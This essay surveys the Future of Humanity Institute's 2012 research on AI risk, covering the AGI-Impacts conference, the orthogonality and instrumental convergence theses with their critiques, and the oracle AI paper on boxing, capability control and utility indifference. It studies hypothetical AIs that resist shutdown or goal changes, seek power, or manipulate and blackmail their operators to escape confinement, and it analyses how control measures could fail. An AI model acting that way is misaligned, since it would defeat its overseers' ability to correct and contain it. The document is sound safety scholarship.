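# The Future of Humanity Institute in 2012: Goals of Superintelligence, Oracle AI, AI Forecasts and the AGI-Impacts Conference

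## The institute, its December conference and the new centre in Cambridge

The Future of Humanity Institute was a small research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and directed it from 2005, and its members came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science and economics. In 2012 the institute produced much of the early academic work on the dangers of advanced AI: two philosophical papers, a study of past predictions about AI, and the first rounds of a survey of experts. That December it also hosted a conference where people worried about advanced AI met people trying to build it. Meanwhile, a philosopher, a cosmologist and a software engineer were setting up a centre at Cambridge to study similar questions.

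Müller and Bostrom define superintelligence in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with general ability at about the human level, as opposed to skill at one task. In 2012 the label also identified the minority of researchers who wanted to pursue general ability directly while most of the field worked on specific problems. The idea of an "intelligence explosion" connects AGI to superintelligence. If people could build a machine of roughly human ability, that machine might build a cleverer one, which might build a cleverer one still.

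An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom's wording, which appears in the University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", so it can include non-human descendants. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed billions would fall outside the definition if the survivors could rebuild. A lasting tyranny might fall inside it even if it killed nobody.

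### The institute in 2012

The institute was based in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but most of its money came from the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary school within the university. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts the School's first grant and its extensions at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012. The School stopped funding the institute directly in 2012 and provided a second round of £1.2 million, for 2012 to 2014, through the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, a new venture that Bostrom also directed. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, the Programme's researchers looked thirty to fifty years ahead and chose particular technologies to study closely, including machine superintelligence.

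AI had not always been the institute's main subject. In its first years the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director, and much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because grants were available for it. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. An early manuscript was ready to share by January 2011, when the institute held its first conference on AI. Bostrom was still working on the book in 2012, and it came out in 2014. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts and produced its own papers. This history comes from Sandberg, a long-serving member of the institute, who warns that it is not unbiased, though that matters less for dates and sums of money than for claims of influence.

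The institute's staff included Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, who came as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. It also included Anders Sandberg, who, with Bostrom, had written a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation (copying a brain's workings in software), and Toby Ord, a philosopher who later wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk for a wide readership. Vincent Müller, another philosopher, joined because of the Programme and did much of the work on the AI conferences. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was the institute's administrator.

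| 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| During the year | The journal *Minds and Machines* publishes Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" and, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, "Thinking Inside the Box" |
| May | Bostrom, Eric Drexler and David Deutsch hold a seminar on the limits of technological progress |
| June | Three founders make public a Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, with Bostrom as an adviser |
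| November | Müller and Bostrom send out the first questionnaires of their survey; the Cambridge founders announce their centre |
| 8–11 December | AGI-12 meets in Oxford, with AGI-Impacts on the 10th and 11th |
| About ten days later | Participants in the two conferences receive the questionnaire |

### The AGI-Impacts conference

The conference on the Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-Impacts) took place at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December. The organisers billed it as the first on its subject. Bostrom and Müller ran the academic side with help from Armstrong, Ord and Sandberg, and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the practical side.

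AGI-Impacts was the second half of a double event that began with AGI-12, the fifth annual conference of researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence. In PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*, the organisers described their series as the only major one wholly about creating systems with general intelligence at the human level and beyond. According to Müller's editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), the AGI researchers themselves proposed connecting the two conferences. The arrangements made it easy for them to attend the discussion of risk. Registration for AGI-12 included free entry to AGI-Impacts, and on both days of AGI-Impacts, its sessions began after lunch, following a morning of AGI-12 tutorials and talks. Bostrom had already given a keynote at AGI-12 on 8 December, on "The Superintelligence Control Problem".

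The attendance figures differ. In his editorial, Müller gives about 150 participants for the main AGI meeting and says the vast majority of them also came to AGI-Impacts. Müller and Bostrom, who polled the participants for their survey, count 111 for the two events together, including seven who came only for AGI-Impacts. On either count, most of the audience at AGI-Impacts, a conference on the risks of AGI, had also come for the main meeting on how to build it.

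The organisers posed seven questions in the call for papers. They asked how best to predict the impact of intelligent and superintelligent machines, and how to combine computer science, mathematics and philosophy in estimating it. They also asked which lines of research people should explore or avoid, and whether anyone could yet lay the foundations for control methods that would lead to workable security protocols. Another question was what could ensure scientific rigour in a subject they called "non-experimental", a concern Müller returned to two years later.

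The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on AI safety and soon afterwards became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered a $1,000 Turing Prize (unrelated to computer science's Turing Award) for the best paper at either conference on safe architectures or goals for AGI. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison won it for "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", a paper on how powerful AI systems might behave in unintended ways and how to prevent this. The paper was on the programme of AGI-12, the conference for people building AGI, in a session on conceptual issues.

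In one of the two keynotes, Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, presented the thesis of the book *Liars and Outliers*, that security has to become a wider discipline concerned mainly with establishing and maintaining trust, which many actors, including state agencies, undermine. In the other, Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher and the founder of Self-Aware Systems, used the example of a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess, as Omohundro (2012) sets out in *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*. The robot can't win if it is switched off, so it has a reason to protect itself. More computing power would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire computing power and the money to buy it. It also has a reason to improve itself, because a stronger player wins more often. These drives follow from the goal without anyone having to build them in. In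 the published version of the talk, Omohundro wrote that the chess goal "motivates harmful activities like breaking into computers and robbing banks". Bostrom made a closely related case that year in "The Superintelligent Will".

Omohundro's main remedy was for engineers to write formal models of a system's hardware and software and use them to prove mathematically that the system has certain safety properties. Omohundro conceded that such proofs are only as good as the models, and proposed working in stages to compensate. Builders would run early systems in very restricted surroundings and use them to design somewhat freer successors. Omohundro called this strategy "Safe-AI Scaffolding". These measures do not protect against systems that other people have built badly or with malice. For that problem, Omohundro pointed to an asymmetry that cryptography exploits. Solving certain computational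 problems takes far more work than checking a solution, which can keep a weaker system from being overpowered by a stronger one.

The organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions after double-blind review. Nine of the 13 texts, counting the two keynotes, appeared in 2014 in a special volume that Müller edited for the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. He dropped "impacts" from the title because the submissions had focused so heavily on danger.

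Omohundro's keynote opens the volume, and two papers on prediction follow. Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh tested five famous forecasts about AI and found them poor. Ted Goertzel argued that progress so far had come from "narrow" AI, but that further progress would depend increasingly on work towards general intelligence for at least the next decade, and more likely the next 25 years.

Five papers concern how to make a general AI behave well, and they differ on whether it can be done at all. András Kornai, among the more hopeful, held that an artificial agent with enough rationality and autonomy will necessarily come to understand what is moral, which would solve much of the problem if true. Miles Brundage found that giving a machine an ethics has serious limits, which better engineering would not remove because they stem from the nature of ethics.

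The other three made proposals about design. Roman Yampolskiy considered which utility function, or numerical score to maximise, an agent should have, and how to stop it from raising the score without doing what the score was for. Ben Goertzel, who had introduced AGI-12, described an architecture meant to keep its benevolent starting goals while it learns and grows more intelligent. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov began from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns from rewards in an unknown environment, and replaced the rewards with values that the agent picks up from more "mature" systems. Brundage's objections apply to both of these last two schemes, because Goertzel's depends on someone having specified benevolent goals correctly at the outset, and Potapov and Rodionov's depends on teachers whose values are worth copying.

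In the last paper in the volume, Sandberg considered whether a software emulation of a laboratory animal's brain could suffer and whether it would have rights. The recordings in *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available* include a talk by Carl Shulman on whether people could use untrustworthy emulations of human brains to make trustworthy ones.

Müller's editorial is surprisingly critical of the research it introduces. It justifies the research with an analogy: nobody would board a plane with a 3% chance of crashing, so even a small probability of human extinction is reason enough to study the matter. The analogy gives a motive for the research but doesn't show that it can find anything out, and Müller had serious doubts that it could.

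The first concerned agency. People hoped to make a superintelligence friendly, to confine it, or to rely on it already being good. Müller observed that all these approaches assume an agent with goals, much like a human. A superintelligence might have no goals and no individuality. Critics of AI such as Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, and more recent cognitive scientists, had given reasons to think AI was unlikely to develop towards full agency. Müller also wondered whether anything can have goals, as distinct from a utility function, without being able to feel pleasure and pain. If not, people must treat a machine with goals ethically as well as control it.

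Müller argued that giving up the assumption of agency makes matters worse, because it leaves little to reason from. Intelligence is not a simple quantity on a single scale, so calling a system intelligent conveys very little about it. The AI of the time was also not specific enough to narrow down the possibilities. A being far cleverer than its investigators might remain unfathomable to them however much they learned. "There is a serious question whether rigorous work is even possible at this point," Müller wrote, and warned that the field's efforts could come to resemble theological speculation. Müller then briefly defended the work on the grounds that cautious progress is better than nothing.

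These doubts apply most to the institute's 2012 arguments about the goals a superintelligent agent would have, since those arguments start from the assumption that Müller questioned. They largely don't apply to a study of old predictions, because the predictions already exist and anyone can check them.

### The centre in Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk grew out of a chance meeting between Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer and co-founder of Skype. According to the University of Cambridge, Tallinn told Price that, when he was feeling pessimistic, he thought an accident with AI was a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. Price was impressed that someone so well established in the industry thought this. He introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the cosmologist and former president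 of the Royal Society, whose book *Our Final Century* (2003) dealt with catastrophic risk.

By the end of June 2012 the three had formed the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. Their founding statement, which The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) reproduces in part, mentions AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. The founders acknowledged that it was hard to assess how serious these dangers were, and found that concerning in itself. They wanted a multidisciplinary research centre within the university and had already recruited advisers, including Bostrom.

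The centre was publicly announced in November, before it had premises or long-term funding. Price argued at the time that a general AI could be dangerous without being hostile. Gorillas are dying out, Price said, because humans shape the environment to suit themselves, not because they bear gorillas any active ill will. Price admitted that such ideas can sound like science fiction, and thought this was itself dangerous because it could keep real risks from being seriously investigated.

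During 2012, the visible link between the two bodies was Bostrom's place among the Cambridge centre's advisers. In the case study cited above, which the University of Oxford submitted to Britain's national assessment of research, it stated that Bostrom's work had inspired the founding of the centre. However, Oxford was arguing for the impact of its own research, and Cambridge's announcement credits Tallinn's worries and mentions Rees's books but leaves Bostrom out. Bostrom likely had some influence, since he advised the founders from so early on, but it is hard to tell how much.

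Most of the joint work took place in 2013. After the November announcement, Price approached the Oxford institute about bidding together for academic funding. In January 2013 they sent their first proposal, "A New Science of Existential Risk", to the European Research Council under the names of Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. It had passed two rounds by late summer, with a final decision due at the end of the year. By then Cambridge's centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities was hosting the new centre, and Tallinn had given the seed money. Ó hÉigeartaigh became the new centre's acting manager while keeping his post at Oxford. Tallinn's donation paid the Oxford institute for part of his time, and the institute could use the money to hire part-time staff. Sandberg names Ó hÉigeartaigh as the centre's founding executive director and credits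 him with a large part in getting it established.

The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford closed on 16 April 2024, after what it described in its closing statement as growing administrative difficulties within the Faculty of Philosophy. The Cambridge centre is still operating, and Feder reports in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) that its first master's students graduated in July 2026.

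## The argument about goals: "The Superintelligent Will"

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that people are misled by their tendency to attribute human motives to machines. He asks the reader to picture a space of all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem utterly different, but they are close neighbours in that space because their brains have nearly the same design. Aliens that had evolved elsewhere would probably still care about food, injury and offspring. An AI need not care about any of these. Its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

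The paper defends two theses, one about which goals a superintelligent agent could have and one about what it would do to achieve them. Both rely on the distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach its final goals.

### Any goal, at any level of intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, that is, working out which actions will bring about a given end. The orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence is one axis of a graph and final goals are the other, nearly every point represents a possible agent.

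The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Bostrom's colleague Armstrong calls the thesis false if taken literally and defends a narrower version, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent.

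Bostrom answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is good and therefore come to want it. The objection fails if the Scottish philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom's answer does not depend on this. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Its mind might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, and its makers might still be able to direct it towards any goal they liked.

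Philosophers also disagree about whether some desires are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pleasure and pain normally, except that he is indifferent to what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the slightest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he suffers like anyone else. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because his thesis is only about skill at planning, and the man may still be excellent at that. He could, for instance, move all his dental appointments to Tuesdays. Bostrom treats morality the same way. There may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, but grasping them might take some further faculty that a superb planner could lack.

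The thesis is about what is possible. It does not imply that a superintelligence with a bizarre goal is likely, or that designers could easily give a machine whatever goal they chose. Bostrom notes that it might be hard to make a machine respect human beings even if people knew how to make one intelligent. Armstrong expects designers to aim at a small part of the space of goals, and treats the thesis mainly as a warning to them that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they have to work on the goals directly.

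### Why different agents might want the same things

Bostrom suggests three ways to make progress in predicting what a superintelligent agent would do, even if it could want almost anything. People might know what goal the designers meant to give it, and trust their competence. If the agent began as a copy of a human brain, it might have inherited that person's motives. Or people might work out what would be useful to the agent whatever it wanted. This third approach relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

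The underlying idea came from Omohundro, who argued in two 2008 papers that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The chess robot in Omohundro's Oxford keynote has these drives. Bostrom calls the papers pioneering but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and can resist through willpower. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

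Bostrom begins with self-preservation. Like the chess robot, an agent whose goal extends into the future usually has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own life. But it may not need to preserve any particular machine, since a program that can copy itself or move to other hardware loses little when one machine is destroyed.

For such a program, keeping its final goals matters more than keeping its body. An agent that wants paperclips will probably make fewer of them if someone changes it to want something else, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom allows four kinds of exception. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might change its goals to please or frustrate others who care what those goals are. It might already have a goal about its goals, such as becoming compassionate.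 Or it might delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of storage and would rarely matter.

Cognitive enhancement is useful because better reasoning leads to better decisions. But it takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need it. Some agents even benefit from losing cognitive capacity. A sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock, where it has less need for it. By contrast, an agent with open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value enhancement very highly, since it might then be able to shape the future alone.

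Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs, but again the benefits have to outweigh the drawbacks for that agent. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, yet the handloom weavers who opposed them may have had good reasons, because the looms threatened to make their skills obsolete. A superintelligence without serious rivals would have fewer reasons to hold back from adopting better technology, though it might avoid a technology that it had no use for or that could threaten its stability.

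Bostrom's boldest claims are about resources. People accumulate wealth largely for social reasons, but he argues that a machine without a society would still have reason to seek more than a modest amount, because matter and energy can serve almost any goal once technology is good enough. Self-replicating space probes would also make them easy to collect, since the agent would only have to build the first one. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to defend it. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks such technology, or whose rivals have already taken everything within reach.

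A modest goal may not limit an agent's demand for resources. Bostrom considers an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it still can't be quite certain that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification, so it has a reason to check. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts out 99% sure of success and that each check, with any repairs, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first three checks raise its confidence to 99.9%, 99.99% and 99.999%. The gains shrink but never reach zero. If checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it will keep checking forever and will want more equipment to check with.

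Suppose each check also carries a 0.05% risk of ruining the set beyond repair. The first two checks are still worth doing, but the third would do more harm than good on average, so the agent stops after two. A harm gives the agent a reason to stop only if the agent cares about it. If it cares only about having 32 paperclips, it won't stop merely because its checks use electricity that people need.

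Together, the two theses suggest that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could still do harm. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi could always use more computers, and it would regard human beings as physical resources and possibly a threat. Its makers might be able to arrange things so that helping people was the best way for it to get more digits, but it would help them only while that remained true.

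### Would a superintelligence correct its own goals?

Defining intelligence as skill in planning makes the orthogonality thesis easier to defend, but it also allows an objection from Vincent Müller, who organised the 2012 conference with Bostrom. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the case for existential risk as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first, it means general intelligence, like that of people but greater, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. They think the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill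 of finding means to a given end.

They then try using the same meaning of intelligence in both premises. If it is general intelligence, they see no reason to believe the orthogonality thesis, because a mind that can reflect on its goals might revise them. If it is instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the machine would be dangerous. A program that plays superhuman Go considers only the board. To become a threat, it would have to look beyond the game, as Omohundro's chess robot does, and notice, say, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But if it can think of that, why couldn't it also think that an honest win is more honourable, or that some things matter more than Go?

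Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI could think all this and still keep its goal. An agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and a paperclip maximiser's only standard is the number of paperclips. If it considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and it will nearly always keep the one it has. The exceptions involve bargains. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts a different goal, and promise to make a huge number of them if it does. The Go program would understand the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility but judge it false, because for that program utility just means games won.

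Häggström admits that this reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind. The assumption would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them compelled the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and the paperclip maximiser would reliably reform only if all three were true. Häggström doubts that they are, and concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Müller and Cannon are right that the orthogonality thesis is not neutral about ethics, but their own hope requires much stronger assumptions. Their main evidence is that people revise their goals, but Bostrom had already offered another explanation for this, which is that people often do not know precisely what their goals are.

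At the December conference, Kornai had outlined an argument that would meet this need without assuming any moral truths. *Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai, 2014) takes it from the philosopher Alan Gewirth. An agent that acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good, at least by its own standards. It cannot act for any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so it must regard these as necessary goods. Gewirth infers that it must claim a right to them. Because it bases this claim only on being an agent with purposes, consistency requires it to grant the same right to every other such agent.

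Kornai proposes turning this reasoning into a formal proof that a computer can check. Kornai hopes to show that a rational machine cannot consistently deny the rights of others, just as no machine, however clever, can square the circle with ruler and compass. Kornai estimates that safety requires no more than one error in 10<sup>64</sup> logical operations, far beyond the precision of any physical safeguard.

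Kornai acknowledges that even a perfect proof would leave difficulties. A machine might not recognise human beings as agents with purposes, or it might tolerate the contradiction, as people often do. Kornai's speculative answer is a further theorem, which would show that agents who reject Gewirth's conclusion can never reason more powerfully than those who accept it. Moral machines would then have an evolutionary advantage and could restrain the others.

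The argument's weakest step seems to be the move from needing freedom to having a right to it. An agent can want its own freedom and know that others want theirs without believing that anyone has a right to anything. Bostrom's distinction between intelligence and full rationality offers a second answer, because a machine that contradicted itself about rights could still plan extremely well.

Armstrong names Kornai's argument as one reason for defending the thesis. He argues that if no intelligent agent could have a certain goal, then a human society with huge resources and a million years could never build an efficient machine with that goal. Nor could a society that was highly motivated to achieve the goal ever do so itself. He finds this very hard to reconcile with human nature. This is a strong argument that intelligent agents with such goals are possible, but Armstrong concedes that it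 does not prove the thesis for the machines people could actually build.

### Does convergence follow?

In his convergence thesis, Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to pursue from what would help it achieve its goals. Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help many people achieve their goals, but few of them try to become one, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail.

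Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. There is no reason to expect it to like any one outcome more than another, and how much it likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes the rest. In a one-off choice between two actions, this agent is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one would save its life.

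Gallow does find three biases. Under a somewhat stronger assumption about the random draw, the agent tends to favour actions that leave less to chance. It also tends to keep its options open. Suppose it can take today's prize or wait for nine others, offered one a day. If each of the ten prizes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will wait nine times in ten. And in many decisions it tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will certainly make it choose A. The three possible results are A with the old desires, B with the old desires, and A with the new ones. If each result is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times in three.

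Other philosophers dispute even the claim about keeping goals. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not violate instrumental rationality, which only requires it to take the means to the goals it has. Häggström gives the natural answer, which is that the agent still has the goal when it decides whether to drop it, and dropping it is usually a mistake by the standard of that goal.

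Keeping options open is also different from staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent chooses between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette. If it plays roulette and survives, it faces the same choice again. Because roulette can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires is often more likely to play. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. The biases that do exist give at best weak support to Bostrom's later claim, in *Superintelligence*, that catastrophe is the default outcome.

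*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the thesis. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one situation offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first, since it loses nothing and may gain. Survival usually fits this description, because a living agent can either do nothing, like a dead one, or do something else. Gallow's roulette game does not fit, since each option offers something that the other lacks.

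Most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can settle them all. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can choose either a "veto", which rules out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely, or a "boost", which gives any one outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. If the agent only wants to avoid one outcome, it should choose the veto, because a boost would leave a 1/6 chance of that outcome. If it wants only one of the four, it should choose the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. So nobody can predict which it will choose without knowing something about its goals.

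An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it liked. Nearly any final goal would then give it a reason to take that power, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt required very large sacrifices. The convergence thesis is therefore strongest for a single machine far more capable than everyone else, the case Bostrom mainly had in mind. We can predict much less from it in a world of many competing agents, and Bostrom too had said that competition might seriously qualify the thesis.

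An agent could also seek some power without disempowering humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) admits to having many goals that money would serve, but would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of punishment, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot would rob the bank because it cares only about chess. Thorstad argues that predicting a catastrophe requires showing that many AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that states can seek power without obliterating all their competitors, since they may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

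Whether real AI systems will be more like the chess robot or more like Thorstad is partly an empirical question. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys themselves. Where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks that language models, which learn from a vast range of human writing, are much less likely to go wrong in this way. To illustrate this, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave moral reasons.

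This is only weak evidence about how a more capable system would act. Häggström's Go program would also understand the moral objection, and a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does when it can act and has something to gain. The danger also doesn't depend on power-seeking being nearly certain. Tarsney points out that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

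## The design analysis: an AI that only answers questions

If an agent with almost any goal could become dangerous, its makers might try to give it almost no way to act. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined one such plan, the oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They wanted to know whether an AI that would be unsafe if free to act could be safe as an oracle. If so, people could use a superintelligence without first giving it flawless goals.

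The paper assumes a fairly simple system that runs on hardware in one place. Its operators can switch it off and restart it, and they can connect or remove the separate store that holds its background knowledge. The paper does not assume that the system means well, and it finds no strong reason to think that the system's intelligence would stop at the human level.

Even the instruction to answer accurately is hard to specify. If a minister asks an oracle what a new tax would do, a complete answer would cover every household for decades and be too long to read, so the oracle has to leave nearly everything out. What it can safely leave out depends on what the minister cares about. Some predictions also come true because they were made. If an oracle forecasts a run on a bank, the forecast may cause the run and so count as accurate.

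The analysis identifies the human operators as the weakest point. An oracle confined to text could still bribe or blackmail them, pretend to be benevolent, or give answers whose effects would eventually lead to its release. In informal role-plays, one person plays the oracle and tries to persuade another to let it out. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) reports that the oracle players succeeded surprisingly often, though a game between two people is weak evidence about a superintelligence. Competition makes the problem worse because a project that fears its rivals has a reason to skip precautions and act on unchecked answers.

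For these reasons the authors preferred questions whose answers people can check and whose results they can reverse. Mathematicians can go through a proof line by line, for example, and withdraw it if they later find a mistake. But the only real test of a plan for reorganising a country's government is to try it, and undoing it may be impossible.

### Three kinds of safeguard

Capability control limits what an oracle can do or know. "Thinking Inside the Box" recommends that every project physically confine its oracle, but this cannot be enough, because the answers have to get out and people will act on them. Operators can also withhold information, for instance about themselves, so that the oracle has less to manipulate them with. However, an oracle that knows little about people will give poor advice about human affairs, and a very intelligent one may work out much of what the operators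 withheld. Restarting the oracle from the same state after each question makes a long-term plan harder to carry out, but the operators will still remember what it told them. The paper also warns against relying on a virtual world that the oracle is supposed to mistake for reality.

Motivational control means shaping the oracle's goals. For example, the goals might concern only a small region of space and a short period, so the oracle would have no reason to plan beyond them. The authors thought a few good ideas might make such limits precise enough to program, but nobody had done it. They were wary of training an oracle with rewards, because it might come to value the reward itself, and the surest way to get more would then be to control whoever hands it out. They found motivational control promising overall, but thought people needed to understand AI systems' motives much better before using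 it.

The remaining approach, checks and balances, uses several oracles to compare answers or look for flaws in one another's work, so that a single lying oracle would stand out. But oracles with similar designs may share the same flaw, and oracles with different designs may gain more by cooperating than by exposing each other. When they disagree, a human still has to decide which to believe.

### Calculated indifference

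Calculated indifference is a form of motivational control that removes one motive without requiring anyone to understand the agent's other goals. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong 2010) works out the mathematics for an AI that might try to disable explosives meant to destroy it. Armstrong applied the idea to oracles in a forum discussion, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. Each answer would pass through a random process with a tiny chance of erasing it before anyone read it, and the designers would make the oracle indifferent to whether its answer was erased.

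Suppose an oracle is choosing between two answers. It values the manipulative answer at 10 if people read it, because they will then do what the oracle wants, and at 4 if the process erases it. It values the honest answer at 7 if people read it and at 5 if the process erases it. Erasure almost never happens, so the oracle will choose the manipulative answer. The designers then change the value of every outcome in which people read the answer from *u* to *u* − *U*(read) + *U*(erased), where *U*(read) and *U*(erased) are the average values of that answer when people read it and when the process erases it.

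| Answer | Read, before | Erased, before | Read, after | Erased, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Honest | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The manipulative answer loses 6 units when people read it and the honest one loses 2, so the oracle now prefers to be honest. Adding these amounts to the erased case instead would also make the oracle indifferent to erasure, but the manipulative answer would then be worth 10 either way and the honest one 7, so the oracle would still manipulate.

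The corrected oracle behaves as if it were certain that nobody would read its answer. Designers could get the same behaviour by giving it that false belief, but Armstrong thought this unwise. Whenever someone did read an answer, the oracle would have to conclude that something impossible had happened.

The method requires designers to find the part of the AI that assigns values to outcomes and change it. A critic in the forum discussion objected that anyone able to do this could instead check whether the AI preferred good outcomes to bad ones. Armstrong replied that knowing what a function is and foreseeing its consequences are completely different. The random event must also stay uncertain and beyond the AI's influence, which is why Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to a coin toss. Someone also has to sort all possible worlds by their history up to that event. People probably can't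 do this, and Armstrong thought leaving it to the AI was potentially dangerous.

Another critic imagined an agent that was indifferent to its own death. It could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for someone to kill it if it lost, so that it would survive only in worlds where it had won. The critic asked whether the agent would then value death as highly as winning. Armstrong answered that the method compares only worlds with the same history up to the random event, and by that point the ticket has already lost in both. The critic accepted this.

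An AI that rewrites itself might still drop the correction, for example if another agent threatened to destroy AIs that have it. The correction also removes only one motive. An AI that ignored the explosives would still have reason to avoid alarming people who could stop it in some other way, and might seem cooperative until it was too powerful to stop. Indifference also gives an oracle no reason to be helpful. The example above works only because it assumes that the honest answer is worth more to the oracle when nobody reads it.

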